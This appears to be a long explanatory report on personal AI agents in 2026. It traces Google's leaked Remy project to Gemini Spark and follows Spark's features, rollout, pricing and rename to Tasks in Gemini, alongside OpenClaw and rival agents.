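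Because of this likeness, an owner who has spent months teaching an OpenClaw agent can switch to Hermes Agent without starting again. Hermes Agent's setup program looks for an existing OpenClaw folder and offers to import it. According to Nous Research's migration guide, the program can import the personality file, memories, skills and the list of commands that the owner has approved. Plain text files make this easy, but a company that stores an agent's memory on its own servers can make it much harder.

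### Who was ahead in early May 2026

After the leak, Bathgate wrote in *Google is building its own OpenClaw alternative* that Google had no outright alternative to OpenClaw. This was true, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all had one. The table compares the agents that an individual or a company could get at the time.

| Agent | Who could use it | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
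| OpenClaw | Anyone able to install it, free apart from model fees | Owner's computer or rented server, through chat apps |
| Claude Cowork | Claude subscribers, from $20 a month | Chosen folders, connected apps and Chrome |
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT subscribers, from $20 a month | Virtual computer in OpenAI's cloud |
| Microsoft's Copilot agents | Mainly companies | Microsoft's office software |
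| Gemini Agent | Google AI Ultra subscribers, $249.99 a month | Web browsing, Gmail and Google Calendar |
| Automatic browsing in Chrome | Paying Google subscribers in the United States | User's own browser |

Anthropic had the best claim to a lead over Google. For $20 a month it offered an agent that could work through a folder of documents, which it had improved every few weeks since January. Google's closest equivalent cost twelve times as much. But this lead was in office work more than in personal assistance. As late as October, Siegler (2026) asked in *The AI Assistant Wars* where Anthropic was in the race to build a personal assistant and whether it cared about consumers at all.

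OpenAI led mainly on timing and price. It had been selling access to Operator for four months before Google sold access to Mariner. It had also hired the best-known builder of personal agents. But most early users had stopped using the product it offered consumers.

The claim is weak for Microsoft, at least where personal agents are concerned. On the day of the Remy report, Microsoft and Google each had an unreleased agent that their own employees were using. Microsoft was strong in business software, but in April Google had expanded Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for companies, with a platform for running and coordinating agents.

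Revenue doesn't show which agent was ahead, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold their consumer agents as part of wider subscriptions. A customer who paid $20 for Claude might have wanted Cowork, Claude Code or only the chatbot. OpenClaw was free, and in February it was costing its creator money. The figure for ChatGPT agent is unusual because it counts people who used the agent itself, and it shows a decline. Claims about who was ahead therefore rest mostly on what each company had released, which is a fair guide to engineering progress but reveals little about which agents people had come to depend on.

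### Whether enthusiasm for OpenClaw was fading

Siegler had predicted in *The Lobster* that the excitement wouldn't last. He compared OpenClaw with OpenSocial, an open alternative to Facebook that Google backed in the 2000s, and argued that polished closed products usually beat open ones. He wrote that most people would never buy a Mac mini to run an agent, just as they never ran their own web servers. He expected the large companies to copy whatever proved popular, and he thought nearly everyone would be using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a year later. In October he wrote that the early love for OpenClaw had "predictably died down".

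He was judging his own forecast and offered no usage figures, but the star counts partly support him. OpenClaw gained about 4,900 stars a day in the first half of February and 3,400 a day in the second half. Between March 2 and May, it gained between 1,400 and 2,100 a day, depending on when in May the guide took its count. The novelty was wearing off, although a project that gains even 1,400 stars a day is still very popular. Novelty can also fade without a drop in use, since someone who relies on an agent every day has no reason to star it twice.

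OpenClaw may have lost some users because of trouble with its models. AI Productivity reports that Anthropic began enforcing terms that restrict the use of Claude subscriptions in other companies' agents, and that OpenClaw had to switch to OpenAI's models. One user found it "dumber and less autonomous" afterwards and preferred Claude Code. This is one person's experience, and the report overstates the switch, because OpenClaw's documentation from early May still gives settings for Claude and some owners were running it with Claude in August. Even so, OpenClaw's position had a weakness, because much of an agent's ability comes from its model, and Anthropic, which made OpenClaw's preferred model, was now selling a rival agent.

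OpenClaw's software also had serious problems that spring. Steinberger had been moving features out of the core program into separate plugins, partly to reduce the risk from malicious code in third-party software. Two releases in late April slowed down gateways, left some installations stuck trying to repair their plugins, and made connections to WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord unreliable. Many users went back to older versions.

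In *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, Steinberger (2026) apologised and admitted that too much of the reviewing, packaging and support still depended on him. He promised a smaller core and a slower, more stable release line for people who needed the agent to work every day. He published the apology on May 5, the same day Business Insider reported on Remy.

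## The Remy report of May 2026 and whether Remy became Gemini Spark

On May 5, 2026, Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing a personal agent codenamed Remy. Two weeks later, Google announced Gemini Spark, which closely fits the leaked description. Remy was very probably an internal name for Spark, although Google doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed this. Much of the coverage also presented Remy as Google's response to OpenClaw, but the evidence for that is weaker.

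### What Business Insider reported

Business Insider's article was headlined "Google is building an AI agent that could be its answer to OpenClaw". Second-hand accounts of it agree on the main findings. According to Arshilsiddiqui's *Google tests Remy AI agent for Gemini*, Business Insider had reviewed an internal document and spoken with two people familiar with the project. They said that Google employees were testing Remy in a staff-only version of the Gemini app. Technology companies call this kind of internal testing of an unreleased product "dogfooding".

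The document called Remy a "24/7 personal agent for work, school, and daily life" powered by Gemini. In further text that Bathgate quotes, Remy would turn the Gemini app into "a true assistant" that could act for its user as well as answer questions. The text also described Remy as "deeply integrated across Google" and able to watch for things that mattered to the user, handle complex tasks unprompted and learn the user's preferences.

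Those few sentences are nearly all that became public about Remy. They read like copy introducing the product to its testers, so they are better evidence of what Google wanted Remy to do than of what it could do in early May. They leave out which Gemini model Remy used and whether it ran on the user's device. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini May Be Getting a 24/7 AI Agent Called ‘Remy’* (2026) noted that nobody outside Google knew how much Remy could do on its own or how it handled permissions.

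Business Insider's sources gave no release date either. Android Authority's *Google may already be testing a 'deeply integrated' agentic solution* (2026) noted that they also hadn't said whether Google meant to release Remy or keep it as a tool for employees. The site thought a public release more likely because of the words "work" and "school". That seems right, since Google would hardly need to advertise help with school in a tool meant only for its staff.

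Google declined to comment on the Remy report. It had said slightly more about Agent Smith, another internal agent that Business Insider revealed. Analytics Insight's *Sergey Brin Signals AI Agents as Future of Google* reports that Agent Smith could automate tasks such as coding, and that Google had to restrict access because so many employees wanted it. A spokesperson said the company was "always experimenting with new ways to build agents" and had nothing to share.

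### What other outlets added

With few details available, two other outlets offered explanations of the name. Android Authority took it for a reference to *Ratatouille*, the animated film in which a rat named Remy secretly guides a kitchen worker's cooking. *Google prepares to launch Remy*, an article from the trade site Techstrong, traced it to a Latin word for "oarsman" and took this as a sign that the agent would do the hard work. Neither outlet cited a source at Google for its explanation. An analyst quoted in the Techstrong article nevertheless found it unsurprising that the name reflected the agent's abilities.

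The same article lists abilities such as summarising emails, drafting replies and organising calendars. These are likely enough, but would be a safe guess for almost any personal agent. The article also says that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw, when OpenAI had only hired its developer.

The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents* (2026) states that Google shut down Project Mariner to make Remy happen. Google closed Mariner one day before the leak and had already moved some of its staff to other work. Both facts fit that explanation, but Android Authority, which had seen the same reports, wrote that it wasn't clear whether Remy was the project those people had joined.

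### The trail from May 4 to May 19

The next evidence came from Google's own software. Several news sites decompile Google's publicly available Android apps, turning them back into partly readable code. These teardowns often uncover text for features that users can't see yet. 9to5Google warns that Google may never release such features and that the site may misinterpret what it finds.

On May 4, the day it closed Mariner and the day before the Remy report, Google released version 17.20 of its Android app for testing. 9to5Google's *Google preps 'Gemini Agent' as your '24/7 digital partner'* (2026) found new text in it about Gemini Agent, a feature available to Ultra subscribers since November. The text described a more ambitious version of the product, "your 24/7 digital partner", which could send messages, share documents and make purchases. It would learn about its user from chats, tasks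 and uploaded files, and would have separate lists for tasks that were in progress, finished, scheduled or waiting for the user's input. When the Business Insider article appeared, 9to5Google concluded that the article and the app text were about the same upgrade.

On May 14, version 17.23 changed the agent's name from Gemini Agent to Gemini Spark, according to 9to5Google's *‘Gemini Spark’ is Google’s upcoming AI agent in the Gemini app* (2026). Some testers could already see Gemini Spark in the app's menu, where it opened a screen with one tab for chat and another for the agent. The suggested tasks were clearing out an inbox, preparing for meetings and compiling a news digest.

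Jetstream's *Gemini Agent Rebrands to “Gemini Spark”* (2026) published some of the lines of text behind the change. One was a message that Gemini Agent would be available again when the user's limit reset. Google had added a copy beside it that differed only in the product's name. The copy's label in the code was also the same, apart from the word "spark" at the end.

On the same day, an X user posted a hidden welcome screen from the web version of Gemini, headed "Welcome to Gemini Spark BETA". TestingCatalog's *Google prepares Gemini Spark AI Agent ahead of I/O launch* (2026) linked it to both Gemini Agent and the direction "previously tracked" under the Remy codename.

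On May 15, more people found ways to switch on Spark, which Google had not yet announced. Android Authority's *Gemini's Spark agent has leaked* (2026) collected their screenshots, which showed Spark working across several Google apps in one task. Users could also write their own skills for recurring jobs.

On May 19, Google announced Spark at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) described it as a "24/7 personal AI agent". Trusted testers would get it that week, and U.S. Ultra subscribers would get it the week after.

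### Whether Remy and Spark are the same agent

The case has two links: one from Spark back to the text about Gemini Agent, and one from that text to Remy.

The link between Spark and the Gemini Agent text is strong, because the rest of the description also moved to the new name. On May 4, Gemini Agent was going to draw on the user's chats, connected apps, location and Personal Intelligence, Google's feature for tailoring answers to personal data. On May 14, the welcome screen gave nearly the same list for Spark. The warnings were similar too, including a notice that Gemini would save login details from its browser. Both names were still in the code, which Jetstream took as a sign of unfinished work. That is consistent with a renaming in progress, though in principle Google could have kept two sets of messages because it planned two products.

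This also means that Remy could have been just an upgrade to Gemini Agent and still have become Spark. If it was the upgrade that 9to5Google had found, Google released it as Spark.

The link from the app text to Remy depends on how well the descriptions match.

| | Remy, in the leaked document | Gemini Agent, in app text of May 4 | Gemini Spark, May 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | "24/7 personal agent" | "24/7 digital partner" | "24/7 personal AI agent" |
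| What it adds to a chatbot | Acts on the user's behalf | Acts on the web and in connected apps | "Does real work on your behalf" |
| Reach | "Deeply integrated across Google" | Connected apps, skills and the web | "Deeply integrated" with Gmail, Docs and other Google tools |
| Learning | Learns preferences over time | Learns about the user with use | Understands the user better with use |
| Where people use it | Staff-only Gemini app | Gemini app | Gemini app |

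No single row proves much, because companies were describing many kinds of agents in these terms by the spring of 2026. At the same conference, Google promised agents in Search that would also work "in the background, 24/7", and Mark Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta wanted to build agents that worked around the clock. The phrase "24/7" would be almost worthless as evidence on its own. The location is stronger evidence, because Remy and Spark were both general-purpose agents inside the Gemini app.

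The dates are the best argument that Remy became Spark. Google can't have built Spark in the two weeks between Business Insider's report on May 5 and the announcement on May 19, so a version of it must have existed when the report came out. Employees had probably been using it too. In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), an interview recorded the day after Google released its new model at I/O, Google's chief executive said he had used Spark mostly for work because it was "mainly available in my corp account", and that he had got it in his personal account only more recently. If Remy wasn't Spark, Google was testing two round-the-clock personal agents for the Gemini app on its employees at about the same time.

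That is possible at Google, where Mariner had overlapped earlier in the year with both Gemini Agent and automatic browsing in Chrome. Remy could also have been a larger project that produced more than Spark. On May 19, Google announced a second agent for the Gemini app, Daily Brief, which goes through a user's email and calendar overnight and prepares a morning summary. The leaked description of Remy included the phrase "Monitor for things that matter to you", which fits Daily Brief at least as well as Spark. But Google traced Daily Brief to an earlier public experiment called CC, so it had its own history.

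Spark may also have a predecessor in Agent Smith, an internal Google agent. *Google's 'Agent Smith' Becomes Internal Hit as Access Is Curbed*, a Particle.news summary of the reporting, describes an agent that employees could instruct from their phones and that kept working without an open laptop. It ran on Antigravity, Google's platform for building and running agents. Spark also uses Antigravity and works with the laptop closed. There is no technical information about Remy to compare. Spark may therefore have taken much of its engineering from Agent Smith and its purpose from Remy. If so, "Remy became Spark" would be true of the product but would leave out Agent Smith's contribution to the engineering.

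Journalists didn't agree on how Remy and Spark were related either. TestingCatalog presented Spark as a continuation of Remy, while Android Authority, writing about the same welcome screen, listed Remy among Google's earlier experiments and called Spark the next step. Neither cited anyone at Google. The company's announcement of Spark doesn't mention Remy, and neither does Pichai's keynote or his Hard Fork interview. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, doesn't seem to have settled the question since.

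This silence is only weak evidence that Remy and Spark are different products, because companies rarely explain an internal codename when they launch a product. Google had also renamed an agent on release before, when Project Jarvis became Project Mariner. A later product that fitted Remy more closely than Spark does would be a stronger reason for doubt. The obvious candidate is the workplace agent that Google Cloud announced in October 2026, but Remy was also supposed to help with school and daily life, so Spark remains by far the best match.

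### Whether Google was answering OpenClaw

Business Insider's headline said only that Remy "could be" an answer to OpenClaw, and none of the widely quoted lines from the internal document mentions OpenClaw or any other competitor. Later coverage was less cautious. By the next day eWeek was calling Remy "widely seen" as Google's response, and the Techstrong article attributed the idea to industry analysts. One of the two analysts it quotes on the subject said that Remy was "rumored to be an OpenClaw competitor", so he may only have been repeating news reports.

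Outlets also disagreed about which competitor Google was answering. The Decoder called Remy a direct response to the lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. T3's *Meet Google's next AI secret agent* compared it with Claude Cowork as well as OpenClaw. When the Spark screens leaked, Android Authority thought Google was targeting Cowork, and TestingCatalog named Conway, an agent that Anthropic had not yet released. Because their answers varied, the reporters probably didn't know Google's motives and were comparing Remy with similar products. Those comparisons are useful for readers but don't show why Google built it.

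Nobody has reported when work on Remy began, so the two weeks between the leak and the announcement don't settle the question. OpenClaw became famous at the end of January 2026, about 15 weeks before Google announced Spark. That would have been enough time for Google to build a quick response, since it already had many of the parts it needed. Steinberger, working mostly on his own, had built OpenClaw and made it famous in less time.

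But those parts are also the main problem for the theory. Pichai described his plan for a personal agent in the Gemini app in May 2025, six months before OpenClaw existed. Google then launched Gemini Agent on November 18, 2025, six days before the first entry in OpenClaw's code history. So Google's plan can't have started as a reply to OpenClaw, and if Remy was an upgrade to Gemini Agent, it continued work already under way.

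OpenClaw may still have affected what Google added and how quickly. The original Gemini Agent carried out tasks when a user asked, while Spark was to work around the clock, respond to triggers and learn new skills. Google also promised that people would soon be able to text or email Spark, and messaging was OpenClaw's best-known feature. Scheduled tasks are weaker evidence of OpenClaw's influence, because ChatGPT agent offered them before OpenClaw existed. Google transferred Mariner staff in March, about six weeks after OpenClaw became popular, and that timing also hints at a connection.

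Pichai's interview offers the most direct evidence of competitive pressure, but the pressure he described was in agentic coding, where a model has to use tools, follow instructions and keep going through long tasks. He said Google was "a bit behind" there. He also spoke of a turning point in coding and said of the leading companies, "we are all responding to it". A personal agent needs the same abilities, so a company behind in coding agents is likely to have trouble with personal ones too. Pichai credited "a couple of startups" with extraordinary progress and mentioned Anthropic by name, but not OpenClaw.

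Pichai's remarks partly support The Decoder's version, in which Google was chasing Anthropic and OpenAI. They don't support including Microsoft among those rivals, because he described Google as the only large company at the frontier. However, he was talking about models, and nobody asked him why Google had built Spark.

Willison (2026) called Spark Google's "upcoming OpenClaw competitor" the day after the announcement. This describes the market accurately, since someone choosing a personal agent could reasonably consider both, but it doesn't show that Google started the project in response to OpenClaw.

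### How the early predictions turned out

The predictions about timing were close. On May 7 Android Authority thought a launch at I/O was probably too soon and expected Google only to discuss its plans. Google went further, although almost nobody outside the company could use Spark on the day of the keynote. TestingCatalog, which had seen the welcome screen, forecast a public beta around May 19 and was off by about a week. Jetstream correctly expected Google to limit Spark to Ultra subscribers at first.

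The May 15 screenshots also suggested that Spark would be able to control Chrome and use files on a person's computer, and Google later promised both features for the summer. Android Authority also suggested that Spark might have its own AI model. On May 3, two days before the Remy report, an X user had spotted a model in Gemini called Spark Robin, with the description "Rich Visual Response". Only the word "Spark" links that model to the agent, and Google announced that the agent would use Gemini 3.5, the new generation of its general models.

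Bathgate made the boldest guess, and it was mostly wrong. He expected Remy to run by default on the user's own device with Gemma 4, a Google model that people can download, and to connect to larger Gemini models in the cloud for harder tasks. He reasoned that people had liked OpenClaw because it ran on their own machines. Google DeepMind had also just announced a way to make Gemma 4 generate text up to 2.5 times as fast on Apple's M4 chip, and the M4 Mac mini was popular with OpenClaw users. Bathgate called this "a clear signal that something like Remy is in the works".

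Google did the opposite with Spark. Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that it runs on dedicated virtual machines in Google's cloud, so users don't have to keep a laptop open. Google planned to bring Spark to its Mac app that summer to work with local files, but the announcement doesn't mention a local model.

Bathgate was right that something like Remy was coming, but a faster Gemma 4 was poor evidence for it, because Google had many other reasons to speed up a model that developers run on Macs. He also assumed that a competitor to OpenClaw would have to share its most famous feature, running on the user's own computer. But many OpenClaw users relied on cloud models and needed the Mac mini mainly as a computer that stayed on. The leaked document described a "24/7" agent, and the simplest way for Google to provide one was to run it in its own data centres.

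## How Gemini Spark works and how it reached users, May to December 2026

Gemini Spark is an always-on agent that runs in Google's data centres and does much of its work inside the user's Google account. Google launched it in May 2026 for American subscribers who paid at least $100 a month. By November 17 it was free in six countries under a new name, Tasks in Gemini, and in the United States it could phone a garage or pay for a purchase. Google had released most of the features it promised in May by then, though users had to wait six months to text or email the agent.

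### The model and the harness

At launch, Spark ran on Gemini 3.5 and the harness from Google's Antigravity platform. The first model of that generation, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out the same day, so Spark almost certainly started on it. Google designs its Flash models to be fast, which suits an agent that may call its model dozens of times for one task.

Google added a newer model, 3.6 Flash, to the Gemini app on July 21, and its *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) lists the launch of 3.7 Flash. It isn't clear when Spark switched to either model, because Google's *Release Notes* (2026) say 3.6 Flash is available to all app users but don't mention Spark. In October paying subscribers got Gemini 4 Argon, which Google built for long and complex work. The free version launched in November runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Opinions of Spark from June may therefore reflect a weaker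 model than the one people use now.

Programmers use Antigravity to write software, so Spark, like Claude Cowork, grew out of a coding tool. Spark has a remote browser in the cloud and a remote computer where it can run code. Running code is useful for errands too. In one of Google's launch examples, Spark checks each month's credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees. It could write a short program to compare every charge with earlier statements, which is more reliable than having the model read through long lists.

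The remote computer keeps its code and files for later sessions until the user deletes them or turns Spark off. In November Google described each account's virtual machine as isolated at the hardware level, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). This isolation protects users from one another but doesn't limit what the agent can do in its own user's accounts.

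### Google's apps and everyone else's

Once the user has connected Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs, Spark can act in them without opening a web page. Google's help page listed the actions in August. In Calendar, Spark can answer invitations, move or cancel events and suggest times that suit everyone. In Gmail, it can search threads, write drafts, reply, forward messages and apply labels. It can also find, rename or delete files in Drive, and create or edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

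The user must approve Spark's planned changes before it edits a shared file. To undo a change, the user opens the file or event from the link in Spark's confirmation message and reverses the change by hand.

Spark couldn't do all of this at first. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), it became able to read comments in Docs on June 29 and to edit private spreadsheets on July 14. But on June 30, Google's *Gemini Spark updates* already suggested asking Spark to build a budget spreadsheet and update it on a schedule. Spark may already have been able to edit spreadsheets it had created. If not, Google suggested this use two weeks before Spark could do it.

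Spark connects to services outside Google through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The first were Instacart, the design tool Canva and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. Dropbox and Zillow followed a week later. Since June 29, users have also been able to connect apps that Google hasn't added, by giving Spark the address of the app's MCP server. A small company can therefore make its service available to Spark users without waiting for a partnership with Google, although each user has to know the address and trust whoever runs the server.

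By October 13, the Gemini app as a whole could connect to more than 40 apps and services, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's announcements. Most of these connections worked only in English and in the United States.

### Tasks, schedules and skills

Google divides an instruction to Spark into three parts. A task is the goal, such as planning a business trip to London. A schedule sets when the work happens, and a skill is a reusable set of instructions for doing it.

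Schedules in Spark can start a task at a set time or when an event occurs. At first, Spark could watch mostly for events in email. On June 30 Google added news sites, blogs, social media, sport, weather, shopping and financial markets, so a user could ask for match highlights as soon as a game ended or a report if a share reached a certain price.

Skills are similar to the add-ons that OpenClaw users download or write. Spark can combine skills and can choose one without being asked when it seems relevant. For example, it could use a travel skill to rebook a hotel room and a writing skill to send the confirmation in the user's style. Google brought skills to ordinary Gemini chats on September 30 and plans to retire Gems, its older way of saving instructions for a particular purpose.

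Spark requires a lot of setup, which had also been a weakness of ChatGPT agent. To make this easier, Google has let users type "interview me" since July 17 to have Spark ask them questions and help them choose their first tasks and write their first skills. The app also suggests popular tasks to copy. While a task runs, a side panel shows the finished, current and planned steps, along with the files that Spark has read or changed.

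### Working in Chrome and on a Mac

On July 30, Google connected Spark to automatic browsing in Chrome, which made sign-in pages less of an obstacle. These pages stop Spark's remote browser, but Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark could now use accounts already open in the user's own browser and, with permission, saved passwords. They suggested using it to schedule viewings of apartments the user had saved, or to research flights and begin a booking. The feature started in the United States.

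The user's computer has to stay awake and Chrome has to stay open for this. If the computer becomes unavailable, Spark may continue in the remote browser, where it might not have the sign-ins it needs. With the laptop closed, Spark is therefore least dependable on the websites where access matters most, although Google promised an agent that never needs an open laptop.

Spark has a similar limit on Macs, where since June 30 it has been able to read and organise only the files the user allows it to see. Google's simplest example is sorting the PDFs in a downloads folder. Two weeks later, the company added remote control, so a user could tell Spark from a phone to find a sales report on the Mac and email the total revenue from it. Anthropic had offered something similar with Dispatch since March.

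The budget spreadsheet shows how the parts depend on one another. Spark reads the invoices saved on the Mac, creates the spreadsheet in Google's cloud and saves a schedule for updating it. When an update is due, the harness can start in the cloud and open the spreadsheet even if the Mac is asleep. But any new invoices are on the Mac, so Spark can't add them until it wakes. This may explain why Google's help page warns that schedules won't run if "your device is off". Taken literally, the warning contradicts Google's main claim for Spark, but it makes more sense for schedules that need local files.

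Google released a Gemini app for Windows on September 10, but its announcement doesn't mention Spark.

### The rollout

Adepu reported in *Google Expands Gemini With Spark, a New Task-Focused Assistant for Users* that Google had begun giving access to American Ultra subscribers, the first members of the public to get Spark. Google then added countries, cheaper plans and features in overlapping steps. The table gives the date each step began, but Google often took days or weeks to reach everyone.

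| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Google announces Spark | Trusted testers, that week |
| Late May | Public beta begins | US Ultra subscribers |
| June 17 | First expansion abroad | Ultra subscribers in many countries, but not yet in India, Japan, Canada or Australia, among others |
| June 29 | Custom MCP apps, Google Keep and Google Tasks | Existing users |
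| June 30 | Mac app and wider monitoring of topics | Ultra subscribers |
| July 1 | Canva, Instacart and OpenTable | Existing users |
| July 7 | Dropbox and Zillow | Existing users |
| July 14 | More countries and languages, editing of spreadsheets and presentations, remote control of a Mac | Ultra subscribers nearly everywhere that Gemini operates, apart from most of Europe and Nigeria |
| July 16 | Cheaper plan | US Pro subscribers, in English |
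| July 30 | Chrome browsing, and Pro access abroad | Chrome: United States first. Pro: more than 160 additional countries |
| August 26 | Gemini Live, the app's voice mode | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| October 12 | "Task" button in the main app | Spark users on phones |
| November 17 | Free access | Users in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India |
| November 17 | Calls, texting, email and Google Pay | US users |

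Adding Spark to Gemini Live let people give it work by talking. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, gave speed as the reason and reported that 63% of Gemini users speak to it. In an example from 9to5Google's *Gemini Live gets productivity upgrade with Spark, Gmail, and other integrations*, a user rambles through half-formed ideas while out, and Spark turns them into an outline in Google Docs. Speech is convenient for this because the outline is easy to correct later, but it is less suitable for sending email, where a misheard name could send the message to the wrong person.

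In May, Google said that Spark would work with outside apps "in the coming weeks", and the first three arrived six weeks later. It also promised that over the summer Spark would get a Mac app, control the user's own browser, and accept texts and emails. The Mac app came at the start of the summer and browser control at the end of July, but users couldn't text or email Spark until November 17, more than nine months after OpenClaw became famous for messaging its owners.

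Google had also promised custom sub-agents, helpers that can take on part of a main agent's job, but they don't appear in its release notes up to November 17. Spark gained a little of the same benefit on July 13, when it began to retrieve and review several sources at once.

### Prices and limits

On the day Google announced Spark, it introduced a cheaper Ultra plan at $100 a month, so Spark never cost as much as Gemini Agent had. The plan also included 20 terabytes of storage and YouTube Premium, so it is hard to say how much of the $100 was for the agent.

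APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users* gives prices of $99.99 for Ultra and $19.99 for Pro. From July 16, Americans could use Spark for about a fifth of the launch price, and about the same as the cheapest plan that included Claude Cowork. Four months later, Spark was free in the United States.

The dates of these quick price cuts fit several explanations. Demand may have been weak at $100, or Google may have been waiting for computing capacity or a cheaper model. Google also often releases new features to Ultra subscribers first and then extends them to cheaper plans, and it may have done the same here.

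In August, Google's help page described limits based on computing power rather than a fixed number of tasks, with higher limits on more expensive plans. A complicated request uses more of the allowance than a simple one, and Gemini warns users who are close to the limit. This is fair in principle, but users can't easily predict how many rounds of the loop an errand will take, so they can't tell how many errands they are paying for.

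The page gave one exact figure, a limit of 15 tasks running at once per user. A scheduled task that came due when a user was at the limit didn't run. Most households will never reach that limit, but someone who uses Spark to watch a dozen topics might, and could miss a scheduled task.

When an Ultra subscriber cancelled, Spark finished the tasks in progress, paused the schedules and turned off the skills. Google kept the schedules and skills, and the subscriber could reactivate them by resubscribing. These rules date from before the free version, and Google's announcement of that version gives no usage limits.

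Free access to scheduled tasks could be expensive for Google. If ten million people each asked for a briefing every morning, Google would have to run at least ten million tasks a day, and many of the briefings would go unread. Google can afford this only with a cheap model or tight usage limits.

### From Spark to Task

Until October, Spark had its own place in the Gemini app's menu, separate from ordinary chat. Li (2026) reported on October 12, in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, that Google was combining the two. "Chat" and "Task" buttons now sat above the text box, and "Task" opened Spark. Users saw a notice in the app about the "new home for Spark".

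Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, found the same design on iPhones and Android phones two days later, but not yet on the web. Chats and tasks now shared one history, which users could filter. A new "Scheduled" menu item led to current and past tasks. Google had tried other wording in September, labelling a button "Assign" in an unfinished version of the design.

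The redesign put Spark in front of people who would never have looked for it in a menu. They also no longer needed to know its name, because the two buttons let them choose directly between getting an answer and having a task done, such as booking a table. The drawback is that users have to choose before they type. An ordinary chat can already use some connected apps, so either button might work for a simple booking.

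By November, Google was calling the product Tasks in Gemini. Users can easily confuse it with Google Tasks, the company's to-do list app, which the agent can add items to.

### Free access, phone calls and payments

*Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the free version on November 17. Google said it was for "hundreds of millions of people", a figure that includes everyone with access, whether or not they used it. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) puts the Gemini app's monthly users at more than a billion. No earlier personal agent had started with an audience that large, and most of those people had never paid for an AI subscription.

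Google limited the most ambitious new features to the United States. People there can text Gemini from their phone's usual messaging app after verifying their number, and can send corrections while a task is running. They can also forward it emails. Google suggests, for example, forwarding a batch of messages from a school so that the agent can add the dates to a calendar. Gemini replies only to the person who forwarded the email, which is sensible because the other recipients haven't agreed to hear from someone's agent.

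The agent can also phone businesses, including several at once, to compare quotes or check whether something is in stock. According to Rijo, Google doesn't offer this in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

Google also changed how the agent pays. In July, Spark handed the task back to the user at the payment step. Now it can prepare the order, show an itemised summary and, after the user approves it on their device, check out with Google Pay. The shop receives a single-use card number instead of the real one. The user can set a maximum price at the start and have the agent wait for an item to come back into stock or fall below that price. Google worked with Visa, Mastercard and American Express on this, using the Agent Payments Protocol standard.

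### What the agent did for Woodward

Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, described three errands of his own. The most complicated began when a warning light came on in his family's 2019 Honda minivan. He asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book a service appointment for early Friday.

The model found the dealerships through Google Maps, phoned both at once, told them it was an AI and waited on hold. It picked a free time in Woodward's calendar, booked the appointment and added it as an event. The errand took less than five minutes. Google designed the agent to show the user a plan for the call and wait for approval before it dials anyone. After a call, the user gets a summary and a full transcript in the chat.

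The agent used direct connections for the map and the calendar, but dealing with the dealerships was harder. A phone call works with almost any business, as long as someone answers, but it is less exact than a command because the agent has to understand a receptionist and has no structured reply to check. Calling two places at once also complicates the task, because both may offer the same Friday slot. The agent must then accept one and decline the other, or Woodward ends up with two appointments.

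His second errand for Gemini was to explain a surprising electricity bill of $389. Gemini went through earlier bills and attributed it to the heat pump, which was switching on at around 4 pm, when prices were at their peak. Monthly bills don't usually show when a particular appliance ran, so Gemini either had more detailed readings or was making an educated guess. This explanation is harder to check than the booking, because a user can confirm it only by changing the heat pump's timer and waiting for the next bill.

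The third errand was buying a USB-C charger. Gemini compared several, asked what wattage and colour he wanted, found a $10 discount code and paid through Google Pay. Asking about the wattage was a good sign, because an agent that guessed might have bought a charger too weak for his laptop.

All three errands succeeded, but Woodward chose the examples to promote his own product. They show that the agent can complete such errands, but not how often it succeeds. Independent coverage adds little. Kerns confirmed that the new button was available, and *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) explained how to switch the feature on and retold Woodward's examples. A more useful test would give the agent the same booking at fifty garages and count the correct appointments.

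Google admits that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Other companies can also limit what it does. A garage can opt out of Gemini's calls, and Steele notes that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform.

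## The launches of autumn 2026: Muse, Dots, Grok Bot and Google's agent for work

Four companies launched always-on agents that work in the cloud between August and October 2026: SpaceXAI's Grok Bot on August 11, Meta's Muse on September 8, OpenAI's Dots on September 29 and Google Cloud's Gemini agent for work on October 8. Muse drew the most attention. It was free for most uses, and Americans downloaded it an estimated 10.2 million times in 40 days. The other three went first to paying subscribers or companies.

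The launches came too close together for any of these agents to have started as a reply to the one before. Fried (2026) called Dots an answer to Muse in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, but the two launched only three weeks apart. Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026, so Meta, like Google, was already testing an agent on its own employees when Remy leaked in May.

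### Grok Bot

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot. The company's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents the new product as "AI teammates". A user creates one or more bots, gives each a job and messages it as they would a colleague. The bots share a cloud computer that has a browser and a command line. They sign in to the user's apps and websites, do the work there, and ask the user when something needs approval.

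The bots can work through ordinary web pages, so they can use services that have no programming interface or MCP connection. They can also sign in to websites, which Spark's remote browser cannot do. They are probably slow and prone to mistakes, as earlier browser agents were.

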